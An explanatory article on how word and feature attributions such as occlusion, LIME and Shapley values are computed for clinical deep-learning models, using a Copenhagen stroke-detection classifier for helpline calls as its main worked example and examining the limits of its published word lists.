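# Word and feature attributions for clinical deep-learning models and how far they can be trusted

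## What a clinical model reads and what an attribution claims

A word or feature attribution is a number representing the share of a model's prediction credited to one input. Developers of clinical deep-learning models (neural networks with several layers of learned arithmetic between the patient's data and the prediction) often publish attributions as a ranked list of the words in a phone call, laboratory values in a record or regions of a scan that raised or lowered the prediction. The list can't be read directly from the network, so developers compute it afterwards using one of several methods, which can give different results. Clinicians and regulators are then shown the list as an explanation of why the model gave its answer. Emergency-call triage is a good main example because its inputs are ordinary words and anyone can follow the steps.

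### From a phone call to an alert

Copenhagen Emergency Medical Services answers two telephone lines for an area of 1.9 million people. The 1-1-2 line is for emergencies, and the 1813 line is for complaints that are not life-threatening but cannot wait for a general practitioner. Nurses, paramedics or physicians take the calls on both lines. One machine-learning system built on these calls flags likely strokes on the 1813 line. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested it on recordings from 2021. Another system flags likely cardiac arrests, and the service adopted it in daily practice after a randomised trial.

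Suppose a woman rings 1813 because her husband's left arm has suddenly gone numb. The telephone system stores the call as audio, at 8,000 samples a second. Software converts the samples into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound carries at each pitch over time. A speech-recognition network turns the spectrogram into probabilities for the letters of the Danish alphabet, and a decoder assembles the most likely letters into a transcript. The transcript is then converted into a long row of numbers recording which words, short word sequences and letter fragments from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The stroke classifier receives only this row, which leaves out the caller's tone of voice and most of the order in which she said things.

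Five small neural networks, each trained on a different portion of the data, each take the row of numbers and produce a score called a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1. The pipeline subtracts each network's own threshold from its logit, averages the five results, and classes the call as a stroke if the average is above the common cut-off. In live use, the call-taker would then get an alert. The 2021 test was retrospective, so Wenstrup and colleagues compared the output with the Danish Stroke Registry instead.

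Two figures describe how well a threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are true cases. Of the 344,030 test calls, 757 concerned a stroke. The system did better than the call-takers on both measures, with a sensitivity of 63.0% against 52.7% and a PPV of 24.9% against 17.1%. It caught about 480 strokes, missed about 280 and raised more than 1,400 false alarms. About three in four of its alerts would still be wrong, so a call-taker who receives one has good reason to ask what triggered it.

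The classifier reads the transcribed words rather than what the caller said, so any explanation in terms of words inherits the speech recogniser's errors. Under European data-protection rules, the Copenhagen researchers could not transcribe 1813 calls by hand, which they needed to do to measure the recogniser's error rate. Shankar, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline*, found that only three of 13 studies reported a word error rate. The rates ranged from 31% to 34%, or roughly one error for every three words spoken.

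### A model with three words

Take a classifier small enough to read. It has three inputs, each equal to 1 if the word occurs in the transcript and 0 if it does not, and it computes

logit = −5 + 3.0 × "numb" + 2.5 × "suddenly" − 2.0 × "fever"

The call about the husband contains "numb" and "suddenly" but not "fever". Its logit is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, above a threshold of 0.5. Here the attributions are the weights, 3.0 for "numb" and 2.5 for "suddenly". They add up to 5.5, which is exactly the difference between the logit of an empty transcript, −5, and the logit of this call. The empty transcript is the reference input, against which a method measures each contribution.

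If the caller had also mentioned a fever, the logit would have been −1.5, and "suddenly" would still have contributed 2.5. But its effect on the probability would have been smaller. Deleting "suddenly" lowers the probability by 0.50 for the call without fever (from 0.62 to 0.12) and by 0.16 for the call with fever (from 0.18 to 0.02). This is a good reason to state attributions in logits.

A local attribution concerns one prediction for one patient. In this call, the attributions are 3.0 and 2.5, with zero for "fever" because the caller never said it. A global attribution summarises many predictions, and the three weights are enough for a model this simple. Clinical papers publish both kinds, sometimes in similar charts.

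A deep network has weights too, but none of them belongs to a word. In the Copenhagen classifier, a single word feeds several inputs at once (the word itself, phrases that contain it, and fragments of its spelling), and the layers above mix these so that the effect of one depends on the others. A network might, for example, give an empty transcript a logit of −5, "numb" alone −4.5, "suddenly" alone −4.5, and the two together 0.5. Deleting "numb" from the two-word transcript lowers the logit by 5, while adding it to an empty transcript raises the logit by 0.5. Both results are correct. If an analyst reports the deletions, the two words' attributions add up to 10, although the logit rose by only 5.5. If the analyst averages over the two orders in which the words could be added, each word gets 2.75, and the sum matches the rise. The analyst has to choose which number to report because the network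 does not determine it, and the choice changes the list of attributions.

Most explanations of deep networks are therefore post-hoc: an analyst computes them from a model that is already trained, without changing it. (The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a short decision tree.) The methods differ in how they get at the number:

- Removal, or occlusion, deletes an input and records how far the model's output changes.
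- A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single case. In LIME, the best-known version, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes it, the analyst generates altered copies of one patient's data, collects the model's predictions for them, gives the closest copies the most weight and fits a small linear model whose coefficients become the attributions.
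- A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added, as in the 2.75 above; SHAP is the usual software for approximating it.
- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input or internal signal, and Grad-CAM draws the result as a heat map, colour laid over the image.
- Attention methods read off attention weights, numbers inside some networks that set how much one position in a text or signal draws on another.

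### Faithful, plausible, or both

In *Before the Clinic*, a set of design principles for healthcare developers, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) ask that an explanation represent how the model reaches its output, not just offer a believable story afterwards. They want attributions to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. Plausibility is how sensible an attribution looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. They also ask for stability, meaning that an attribution should change little when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or alters the input slightly, so that two nearly identical patients don't get very different lists.

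Plausibility is by far the easiest of these to check, because a clinician only has to read a list. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* uses a classifier to search Chinese progress notes for recorded reasons to protect a patient against stress-related damage to the stomach lining. A table compares the treatment guideline with the ten terms that had the highest SHAP values. Two terms match the guideline directly ("anticoagulation" and "trauma"), seven match indirectly, and the tenth, "meniscus injury", is marked as a possible artifact. A term that makes no medical sense may be a sign of a problem with the model, but the comparison cannot show that the list is faithful. A method that got the model's arithmetic wrong could still produce ten perfect matches, and "meniscus injury" may well correctly identify something odd that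 the classifier learned.

### Used by the model, associated with the disease, cause of the illness

Suppose the caller adds that her husband takes a blood thinner, and this term receives a large positive attribution. Blood thinners were among the terms that weighed most in the Copenhagen stroke predictions. A reader could easily infer more from the attribution than it supports.

Did the model use the word? This is what an attribution addresses, and it answers well or badly according to how faithful it is.

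An attribution describes what the model uses, which can differ from how often a word occurs in stroke calls. Blood thinners probably come up more often in stroke calls than in other calls, since doctors prescribe them to people at high risk of clots, but confirming this requires counting calls. If "numb" and "arm" nearly always occur together, training may put all the weight on "numb" and none on "arm". The attribution for "arm" is then zero, which is faithful to the model, although the word is as good a sign of stroke as "numb". A model can also rely on a word that is linked with the disease only in the data from one hospital.

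The classifier provides no evidence about whether the blood thinner caused this man's symptoms. The drug lowers the risk of a stroke from a clot and raises the risk of one from bleeding, and it takes a brain scan to tell which he has had, if he has had a stroke at all. A reader who took the attribution to mean that the drug caused his symptoms might advise him to stop a drug that protects him.

Some clinical papers now include this warning. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, cautions that SHAP contributions "quantify statistical association within the model, not causal effects", so a high SHAP value for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing it would change the outcome. The qualifier "within the model" is needed because SHAP does not measure associations in patients. *Integration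 of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* notes that SHAP is by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical literature, but that its popularity is not evidence of causal validity.

### How often developers use each method

Counts depend heavily on which studies a review includes. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) included only studies that used an explanation method, across imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026) applied the same condition to deep-learning models of voice and speech, which are the most similar to the helpline systems. Reviews of electrocardiograms (*Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*), photographs of the mouth (*A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*)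 and palliative care (*Machine Learning in Palliative Care*) counted every study of their clinical task, whether or not it used an explanation method.

| Review | Studies | With any explanation | Methods, by number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 | 36 | SHAP 21, Grad-CAM about 12, LIME about 11 |
| *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* | 30 | 30 | t-SNE 9, ablation 8, Grad-CAM 6, SHAP 3, attention 2, LIME 1 |
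| *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* | 121 | 59 | Grad-CAM 18 |
| *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* | 127 | 47 | Grad-CAM 31, attention maps 5, SHAP 3, saliency maps 3, LIME 1 |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 | 61 | feature rankings 45, SHAP 9, attention 1, LIME 1 |

The choice of method depends largely on the kind of data. Grad-CAM is the most common method for images and data drawn as images, and SHAP or a plain ranking of features is the most common for tables of measurements. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reports that attention is the most common choice for text, but gives no count. Voice and speech studies differ from the rest in most often using t-SNE, which plots how a network groups its cases and attributes nothing to any input. Ablation, by contrast,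 removes a whole group of inputs or a component of the model and measures the loss in performance.

These counts don't measure the quality of the methods. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular clinicians, remarks that researchers reuse the same few methods because they are popular, not because anyone has compared them systematically. In several fields, the most common choice is to use no explanation method. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no dedicated explanation method in 153 of 169 studies, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in only 40 of 213.

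### What developers, clinicians and regulators want

Developers mostly want explanations to help them find faults. According to the voice and speech review, they use explanations to locate errors and biases, expose spurious correlations, and watch for drift once a model is in service. A global attribution is often enough for this, and its most useful result is an implausible word or feature ranked near the top.

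Bakumenko and colleagues draw on interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which clinicians asked to see the variables behind a prediction, both for the individual patient and for patients in general. Those in intensive care also wanted to know what change in the patient's state had led to the prediction, and they regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. One intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". The three-word model's equation would meet that request in one line, but for a deep network an attribution is only a substitute for the equation.

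Published explanations often don't meet these wishes. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that explanations were usually global rankings of features and seldom covered the individual patient. By contrast, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that 49 of 61 studies gave only local explanations, which cover individual cases. Explanations of either kind may be published without being tested on their intended users, as they were in all 30 voice and speech studies.

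Regulators and hospital safety officers want evidence they can file and audit, including evidence about who is liable when a prediction does harm. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding aggregated SHAP values to two British health service documents: the hazard log, which records what could go wrong with a product, and the clinical safety case, which argues that the product is safe enough to use. General frameworks such as the EU AI Act are less specific. Bakumenko and colleagues point out that these frameworks name transparency, robustness and accountability as goals but leave the developer to decide what a clinical model should show.

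## Removing one word at a time from stroke calls

Wenstrup and colleagues used occlusion to make two ranked lists of 30 words for the Copenhagen stroke classifier, one for calls that the model classed as stroke and one for all other calls. "Ambulance" came first on the stroke list, although it is not a symptom. How much a reader can conclude from that depends partly on the calls used to make the list and partly on how the ranks were calculated from deleting each word.

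### How the researchers labelled the calls

The researchers labelled the training calls using hospital diagnoses, because a model trained on the call-takers' own diagnoses would have learned to repeat their misses. Every Danish resident has a civil registration number, and the Danish Stroke Registry records patients admitted within five days of their first symptoms whose final diagnosis is a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a blockage that clears by itself). A call counted as a stroke if its registration number matched a patient in the registry and the patient's reported onset fell between 72 hours before the call and 24 hours after it. The window is wide because recorded onset times are uncertain, but it probably also includes a few calls about unrelated complaints made the day before the stroke.

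In a post on the background to the paper, Wenstrup and colleagues say that matching patients to calls was a major challenge. They found the audio for 2,361,178 contacts from 2015 to 2021 but not for another 2,730,199, though they saw no obvious pattern in what was missing. The training data included about 1.39 million helpline calls with 3,471 strokes and about 156,000 calls to the 1-1-2 emergency line with 3,899 strokes. The emergency line supplied about a tenth of the calls but more than half of the strokes. When the researchers trained without those calls, sensitivity on the helpline fell from 63.0% to 60.4% and PPV from 24.9% to 22.2%.

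The five networks in the ensemble share one design, a plain stack of layers called a multi-layer perceptron. They read n-grams, which are words, word sequences and letter fragments. For example, "arm", "left arm" and the letters "umb" could each be one input. The researchers divided the helpline training calls into five parts. They trained each network on four parts and all the emergency calls, and used the remaining part, a different one for each network, to decide when to stop training. They also tried more elaborate designs, including a language model pre-trained on Danish text, but none did significantly better. They suspect that a few thousand strokes were too few for such models to learn anything more complex.

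### Call-takers and model on the 2021 calls

In the 2021 test, the model's sensitivity was 10 percentage points higher than the call-takers', and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap (62.0% to 64.1% for the model, 49.2% to 56.4% for the call-takers). With a lower threshold, the model could have reached a sensitivity of about 73% and still had a higher PPV than the call-takers. Its sensitivity was higher for people aged 65 and over (66.3%) than for younger adults (54.1%). Its alerts were correct more often for men (28.1%) than for women (21.9%), and the same was true of the call-takers' judgments.

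This comparison depends on what counts as success for a call-taker. Call-takers got credit for a stroke only if they selected the stroke category and sent an ambulance with the appropriate urgency. The test left out 231,009 calls from 2021 in which the call-taker had selected no category. Jonathan Wenstrup, the first author, said in a 2024 VJNeurology interview, *AI to improve recognition of stroke symptoms in calls*, that call-takers recognise about half of the helpline's strokes if these calls are excluded, but only about one in four if they count as misses. The exclusion therefore favoured the call-takers. It also favoured the model, but less, because the model's sensitivity on the excluded calls was 48.3%.

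A call-taker can also suspect a stroke but record something else. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports this from the emergency line in Bergen, Norway. Operators there had a sensitivity of 63.4% when only their recorded codes were counted, and 76.8% under a revised method that looks beyond the codes. That 13-point difference is larger than the Danish model's 10-point lead. Some of the strokes that the Danish model caught and the call-takers "missed" may therefore be ones that a call-taker mentioned aloud but filed under another heading. However, the Norwegian correction can't simply be applied to Copenhagen, because the two services work differently, and the Danish model also raised fewer false alarms than the call-takers did.

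No trial of the stroke model appears to have been published. Wenstrup and colleagues call their study "only the first step", and in an earlier VJNeurology interview Wenstrup said the eventual product would show a pop-up when the chance of stroke is high. In June 2026 Iversen and colleagues still knew of only one comparable model, the Danish one. Iversen's model combines the call with hospital and prescription records and reached a sensitivity of 80.6% and a PPV of 54.1%. However, strokes made up 23% of the calls in that study, compared with 0.22% in the Copenhagen test. At the Copenhagen rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV below 1%.

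The Danish company Corti developed the stroke model with the researchers. According to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026), the Seattle Fire Department has run Corti's AI on all its medical calls since December 2023 without telling the public. This deployment is not evidence of how the Copenhagen stroke classifier performs in live use.

### From a deleted word to a rank

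Suppose the transcript of the call about the husband contains the phrase "his left arm is suddenly numb". To measure "arm", the analyst deletes every instance of the word from the transcript and only then converts the text into numbers. The order matters because one word feeds many inputs. An analyst who merely set the input for "arm" to zero would leave "left arm" in place, along with any letter fragments, and the networks could go on responding to those. Deleting the word first removes all of them at once. (It can also create something new, since "left" now stands next to "is".)

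Each of the five networks then produces a logit for the full transcript and another for the shortened one. Wenstrup and colleagues define the impact of word w in call d as the mean difference:

i(d,w) = (1/N) × Σ [z(n,d) − z(n,d,w)]

Here N is 5, the sum runs over the networks, z(n,d) is network n's logit for the full transcript, and z(n,d,w) is its logit without the word. If the five differences for "arm" were 1.0, 0.3, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the impact would be 0.6. This average does not show that one network relied on the word six times as heavily as another. Each network also has its own threshold, but it is constant and cancels in the subtraction.

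The researchers used logits for the reason illustrated earlier with the three-word model. The distortion is much larger than in that example when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising the logit from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011 to the probability, while raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 adds 0.245.

Logits have the opposite drawback. A word that lowers the logit from 1 to −1 cancels an alert and gets an impact of −2. A word that lowers it from −8 to −10 gets the same impact, although the probability was already about 0.0003 and nobody at the helpline would notice the change. Most calls are about things like tetanus shots and sore knees, so the list for non-stroke calls may consist largely of words that only lower an already tiny probability. Counting the calls in which deleting a word changes the classification would be closer to what a call-taker cares about.

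The last step turns thousands of impacts into one ranking score per word:

r(w) = Σ sgn(i(d,w)) × i(d,w)²

The sum runs over the calls, and sgn is the sign, +1 or −1, so a word that lowers the logit still counts as negative after squaring. Squaring favours rare, strong words over common, weak ones, as the researchers intended. Three invented words illustrate the effect.

| Word | Calls | Impact in each call | Plain sum | Ranking score r(w) |
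|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 2.0 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 100 | 1.0 in half of them, −1.0 in the rest | 0 | 0 |

Word A leads by a wide margin when words are ranked by plain sum. After squaring, word B overtakes it because of four calls. Word C strongly changes the output in every call that contains it, but it would never appear on either list because its positive and negative effects cancel. Neither ranking is the correct one, so a developer who publishes a ranking should also publish the formula, as Wenstrup and colleagues did.

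### The two lists

The researchers printed the 30 highest-ranked words for calls classed as stroke and the 30 lowest-ranked words for calls classed as non-stroke, translated into English. The first 15 of each were these:

| Rank | Stroke predictions (1,897 calls) | Occurrences | Non-stroke predictions (342,133 calls) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambulance | 1,680 | tetanus | 4,378 |
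| 2 | blood clot | 895 | pregnant | 8,749 |
| 3 | left | 1,108 | cut | 7,592 |
| 4 | right | 1,050 | bandage | 4,561 |
| 5 | double vision | 84 | Amager (a location) | 23,776 |
| 6 | the words | 344 | o'clock | 94,436 |
| 7 | suddenly | 783 | the emergency room | 42,809 |
| 8 | arm | 709 | the police | 2,903 |
| 9 | side | 1,139 | swollen | 60,559 |
| 10 | stroke | 117 | over-the-counter | 4,641 |
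| 11 | double | 113 | the neck | 30,151 |
| 12 | control | 134 | fever | 112,586 |
| 13 | call | 39 | prescription | 5,450 |
| 14 | numb | 94 | centimetre | 12,026 |
| 15 | minutes | 763 | the knee | 8,875 |

Wenstrup and colleagues find the lists reassuring. On the stroke side they see names for the disease ("blood clot", "stroke"), symptoms ("double vision" and, further down, "difficulties speaking" and "hangs"), the side of the body affected, and sudden onset. On the non-stroke side they see other conditions, treatments unlikely to come up in a stroke call, and institutions that rarely deal with strokes. They conclude that the model relied on relevant features. In the previous section's terms, this is a finding about plausibility.

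The table gives ranks and counts but no scores, so a reader can't see whether "ambulance" leads by a little or by a lot. The counts do allow some rough comparisons. "Double vision" occurs 84 times and outranks "suddenly", which occurs 783 times. If both words always raise the logit, the typical impact of "double vision" must be at least three times as large, since √(783/84) is about 3.1. By the same reasoning, "incoherent", which occurs 15 times and ranks above "hangs", with 628 occurrences, has at least six times the typical impact. "Ambulance" is so common that it could have reached first place with less than a quarter of the impact of "double vision", so its rank doesn't prove that it moves the output most in any single call.

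Both lists are global, but i(d,w) is a local attribution. The analysis computed it for every word it tested in every call, then added up the values to rank the words. In the 2024 interview with VJNeurology, Wenstrup said that one usually can't tell what the prediction for a specific patient came from, only which words matter "on the large scale". A pop-up could in principle still show the three or four words with the largest impact in the call at hand, though the published lists would be a poor guide to which words would appear.

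### The call-taker's judgement in the transcript

The paper discusses "ambulance" separately from the symptoms. Call-takers on the 1813 line rarely send ambulances, so the word may be a strong sign that the call-taker has recognised an emergency, a sign that "the model has learned to mimic". In the later interview, Wenstrup was less cautious and listed "needing an ambulance" with double vision and slurred speech as words people normally associate with stroke.

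Which reading is right matters in practice. When a wife says "I think he needs an ambulance", the call-taker may not have acted on that information yet. An alert that depends on a nurse saying "I'm sending an ambulance" arrives too late to help, because she has already decided. The classifier can't distinguish these cases because its input doesn't record who said what, and the 2021 test counted a correct flag as a success in both.

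Mimicry can't fully explain the model's results. The model's sensitivity on 757 strokes was 10 points higher than the call-takers', so it must have flagged at least 78 strokes for which no call-taker had both chosen the stroke category and sent the appropriate ambulance. But the Norwegian figures suggest that a call-taker may voice a suspicion without coding it, so that the suspicion appears in the transcript but not in the official record. Repeating the test on transcripts cut off just before the call-taker first mentions an ambulance would measure how much of the 63% depends on the call-taker's own recognition.

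"Ambulance" is probably not the only such trace. The non-stroke list also includes "o'clock" and "Amager", a part of Copenhagen, which the paper's groupings don't explain. They may be there because a nurse who has judged a complaint to be minor offers an appointment in Amager at three o'clock, or tells the caller to try the pharmacy, which is also on the list. These words would then be effects of her judgement rather than evidence about the patient.

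The call-taker's questions also affect the word counts. If the occurrence column counts calls, as its symbol suggests, "left" occurs in 1,108 of the 1,897 flagged calls and "right" in 1,050, so at least 261 calls contain both. Few patients have symptoms on both sides, so in many of these calls someone was presumably asking which side it was, or asking the patient to lift one arm and then the other. A high rank for "left" is therefore equally compatible with a model that responds to callers describing one-sided weakness and one that responds to call-takers testing for it.

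### When two words do the same job

Deletion has another weakness, which would remain even with perfect transcripts and a single speaker. The effect of removing one word depends on whether the remaining words can replace it.

Suppose a model uses two words, "slurred" and "incoherent", and a call contains both. The logit is −3 without either word and 1 with both, so together they raise it by 4. Either word alone might produce the full increase, the increase might require both, or each word might add 2 regardless of the other.

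| Model | Logit with neither word | With one | With both | Impact of each word | Sum of the impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both words are needed | −3 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Each word adds 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the first model, deleting "slurred" changes nothing, because "incoherent" still holds the logit at 1. Deleting "incoherent" changes nothing either. An analyst who went by the impacts would report that neither word matters, although the call's classification rests entirely on the two of them. In the second model the impacts add up to twice the real change, much as they did for "numb" and "suddenly" in the previous section. Only in the third do they add up correctly. (A Shapley value would be 2 for each word in all three models, which fixes the sum but makes the models indistinguishable.)

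The ranking formula widens these gaps because it squares each word's impact. For the same real change in the same call, each word adds 0 to its ranking score in the first model, 4 in the third and 16 in the second. Words that the model needs in combination therefore tend to rank higher, while words with good substitutes tend to rank lower.

Stroke calls often contain several expressions that can substitute for one another. The published list has "difficulties speaking", "slurred speech", "incoherent" and "not making sense", all of which describe trouble with speech. A caller who describes a textbook stroke will use several such expressions, so deleting any one of them may barely move the logit. The impact of a word is large when the caller mentions only one symptom, once, so the clearest strokes may contribute least to the list.

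Danish grammar adds to the problem because the definite article is an ending. "Ambulance" and "ambulancen" (the ambulance) are therefore separate words, ranked 1 and 19 on the list. By the same count as for "left" and "right", at least 304 of the flagged calls contain both forms. When the analyst deletes "ambulance" from one of these calls, "ambulancen" remains with most of the same letter fragments, and the networks can respond to those much as before. The measured impact of "ambulance" may well be too low as a result. "Blood clot" and "blood clots" overlap in the same way.

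An analyst can reduce this problem by deleting words in groups. Testing every pair in a transcript with 300 different words would take 44,850 tests, but a clinician could draw up a few dozen groups in an afternoon, such as all forms of "ambulance", all expressions for trouble with speech, and all words for one side of the body. If deleting the whole speech group lowers the logit by 4, but deleting any single word in it lowers the logit by no more than 0.2, the model relies on speech symptoms and the single-word ranking doesn't show it.

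### Words the recogniser got wrong

The speech recogniser's errors also carry over into the word lists. Its developers had trained it for an earlier project on 3,811 hand-transcribed calls to the emergency line (173 hours). The researchers could not measure its error rate on the helpline, so they compared recognisers by how well the stroke classifier performed with each. The classifier did slightly better with their recogniser than with Whisper, an openly available model from OpenAI.

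Wenstrup and colleagues defend this as the more suitable test, and their argument is good for their purpose. A word error rate counts all mistakes equally. A recogniser that drops every "uhm" and writes "clot" for "clots" will have a high error rate, although these mistakes do little harm. The rate will be low if a recogniser fails only on rare words such as "haemorrhage", even though it loses the most important evidence.

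The argument supports the accuracy figures much more than the word lists. A classifier can perform well on faulty transcripts by learning the faults. If the recogniser regularly turns "numb" into some other string, the networks can learn to associate that string with stroke, and the attribution will go to a word that nobody said. If the recogniser gets "numb" right half the time, the attribution is divided. A word it never gets right can't appear on the list, however many callers use it. To interpret the lists, readers would need the recogniser's error rate for each of the 60 words. The researchers could not compute an overall error rate, and that would not have been enough anyway.

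Evidence from other settings suggests that the transcription errors could be substantial. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* lists street noise, sirens, echoing stairwells and chaotic households among the things that make emergency speech harder to transcribe than speech in a controlled clinical setting. In *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of first-person recordings of emergency care, the best of four recent recognisers had a word error rate of 0.31, though on only ten samples, which were recorded at the scene rather than over the phone. For medical vocabulary, Corti (2026) reports a 1.4% error rate for its newest English system and between 17% and 19% for four general-purpose systems. The company is advertising its own product, and none of its figures are for Danish, but a tenfold spread between systems would be reason enough to check the recogniser before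 interpreting the words.

A later version might not use a transcript. Healthcare in Europe quotes Wenstrup on the possibility of training the model directly on the audio, so that a slurred voice could count as evidence. An analyst would then have to remove stretches of sound instead of words.

### One training run, and mostly false alarms

Neural networks start from random numbers, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Wenstrup and colleagues therefore averaged their performance figures over 11 runs of the whole ensemble and reported confidence intervals. For the occlusion analysis, they used only the run with the median F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and PPV). The lists have no error bars, so readers can't tell whether "ambulance" came first in all 11 runs or only in this one. Other studies have had to measure how far attributions shift when developers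 retrain a model. The lower ranks are especially doubtful. "Not making sense" is last on the stroke list with 14 occurrences, and because the formula squares each impact, two or three unusual calls could have put it there.

The researchers had the other ten runs, so they could have repeated the analysis on each and reported the range of ranks for every word. This would have taken computing time but no new data.

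The researchers also did not inspect any calls manually, so they could not check how a word was used in its sentence. "Fast" might describe how the symptoms came on or how soon the ambulance would arrive. "Control" and "call", at ranks 12 and 13, have no obvious link to stroke. "Blood clot" might refer to what the caller feared, what the call-taker suspected, or a clot the patient had in his leg ten years ago. Reading even 50 of the flagged calls would resolve much of this ambiguity, but the privacy rules that kept the researchers from transcribing the calls also make that difficult to arrange.

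Perhaps the easiest limitation to overlook is that the stroke list ranks the words that lead the model to flag a call, rightly or wrongly. The 1,897 calls behind this list and the 342,133 behind the other add up to 344,030, exactly the number of calls in the 2021 test, so most of the 1,897 were false alarms from that test. "Double vision" may rank high because it identifies strokes that call-takers overlook or because it sets off false alarms for people with migraine, and the ranking would look the same. Because the researchers know which flagged calls were strokes, they could rank the words separately for correct flags and false alarms. A developer who wants fewer false alarms would start with the words that rank high only for false alarms.

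## LIME and Shapley values for clinical text and records

When a caller describes one symptom in several ways, deleting one word at a time can make all of those words look unimportant. LIME and Shapley values are two common ways to address this problem. In both, the analyst deletes words in many combinations and uses the model's outputs to estimate each word's contribution to the prediction. The two methods weight the combinations differently, and both depend on choices that readers of the final list of word scores rarely see.

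### How LIME fits a simple model around one call

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. The analyst only needs to send inputs to the model and record the outputs. Suppose the call about the husband's numb arm contains 60 different words. The procedure has five steps:

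1. Turn the transcript into 60 switches, one per word, all set to 1.
2. Make an altered copy by choosing at random how many words to keep and then which ones. Set the other switches to 0 and delete those words. Repeat this several thousand times.
3. Send every copy to the model and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original transcript.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the switches, using no more than K words. Its coefficients are the attributions.

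The linear model is the surrogate. The fitting step looks for the surrogate g with the smallest weighted error:

error = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The sum runs over the copies z, where f(z) is the complex model's output for a copy, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The general version also penalizes complicated surrogates, which for text means ruling out any surrogate with more than K words. Ribeiro and colleagues select the K words with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the words that remain.

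LIME weights each perturbed copy z of the transcript by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and the analyst chooses σ. Under cosine distance, a common choice for text, a copy that keeps half of the words is at a distance of about 0.29. This copy counts about a quarter as much as the original if σ is 0.25, and 92% as much if σ is 1. Two LIME explanations of the same call can therefore describe the model's behavior over quite different neighborhoods if they use different values of σ.

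The earlier example with "slurred" and "incoherent" shows how much this matters. Three different models gave a logit of −3 without either word and 1 with both. Two words allow only four possible copies, so the surrogate can use all of them. (LIME usually fits probabilities, but logits keep the numbers comparable.) In the "narrow" column, the full call has a weight of 1, each copy with one word has 0.5, and the empty copy has 0.1. In the "wide" column, all four have equal weight.

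| Model | Deleting one word | LIME, narrow | LIME, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Both words are needed | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Each word adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With narrow weights, LIME behaves much like single-word deletion. With wide weights, it no longer misses words that can replace each other, but it also stops distinguishing the three models. The models still differ in the surrogate's error, which in the wide column is 1 on every copy for the first two models and 0 for the third. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing this to users, which would warn them when a straight-line summary leaves something out.

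The second step draws copies at random. Sixty words allow about 10¹⁸ different copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing example. A second run draws different copies and gets somewhat different coefficients. Because LIME lists only K words, a small difference can remove a word that narrowly made the list in the previous run. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Fixing the random seed makes the list reproducible but hides the variation, which a developer could measure by running LIME ten times with different seeds.

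### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on game theory and divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are words and the winnings are the rise in the logit. The Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set S of words other than i, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when word i is added. The first bracket is the share of all word orders in which the words in S, and no others, come before i. The formula therefore averages this change over all orders, with orders that have the same words before i grouped into one term.

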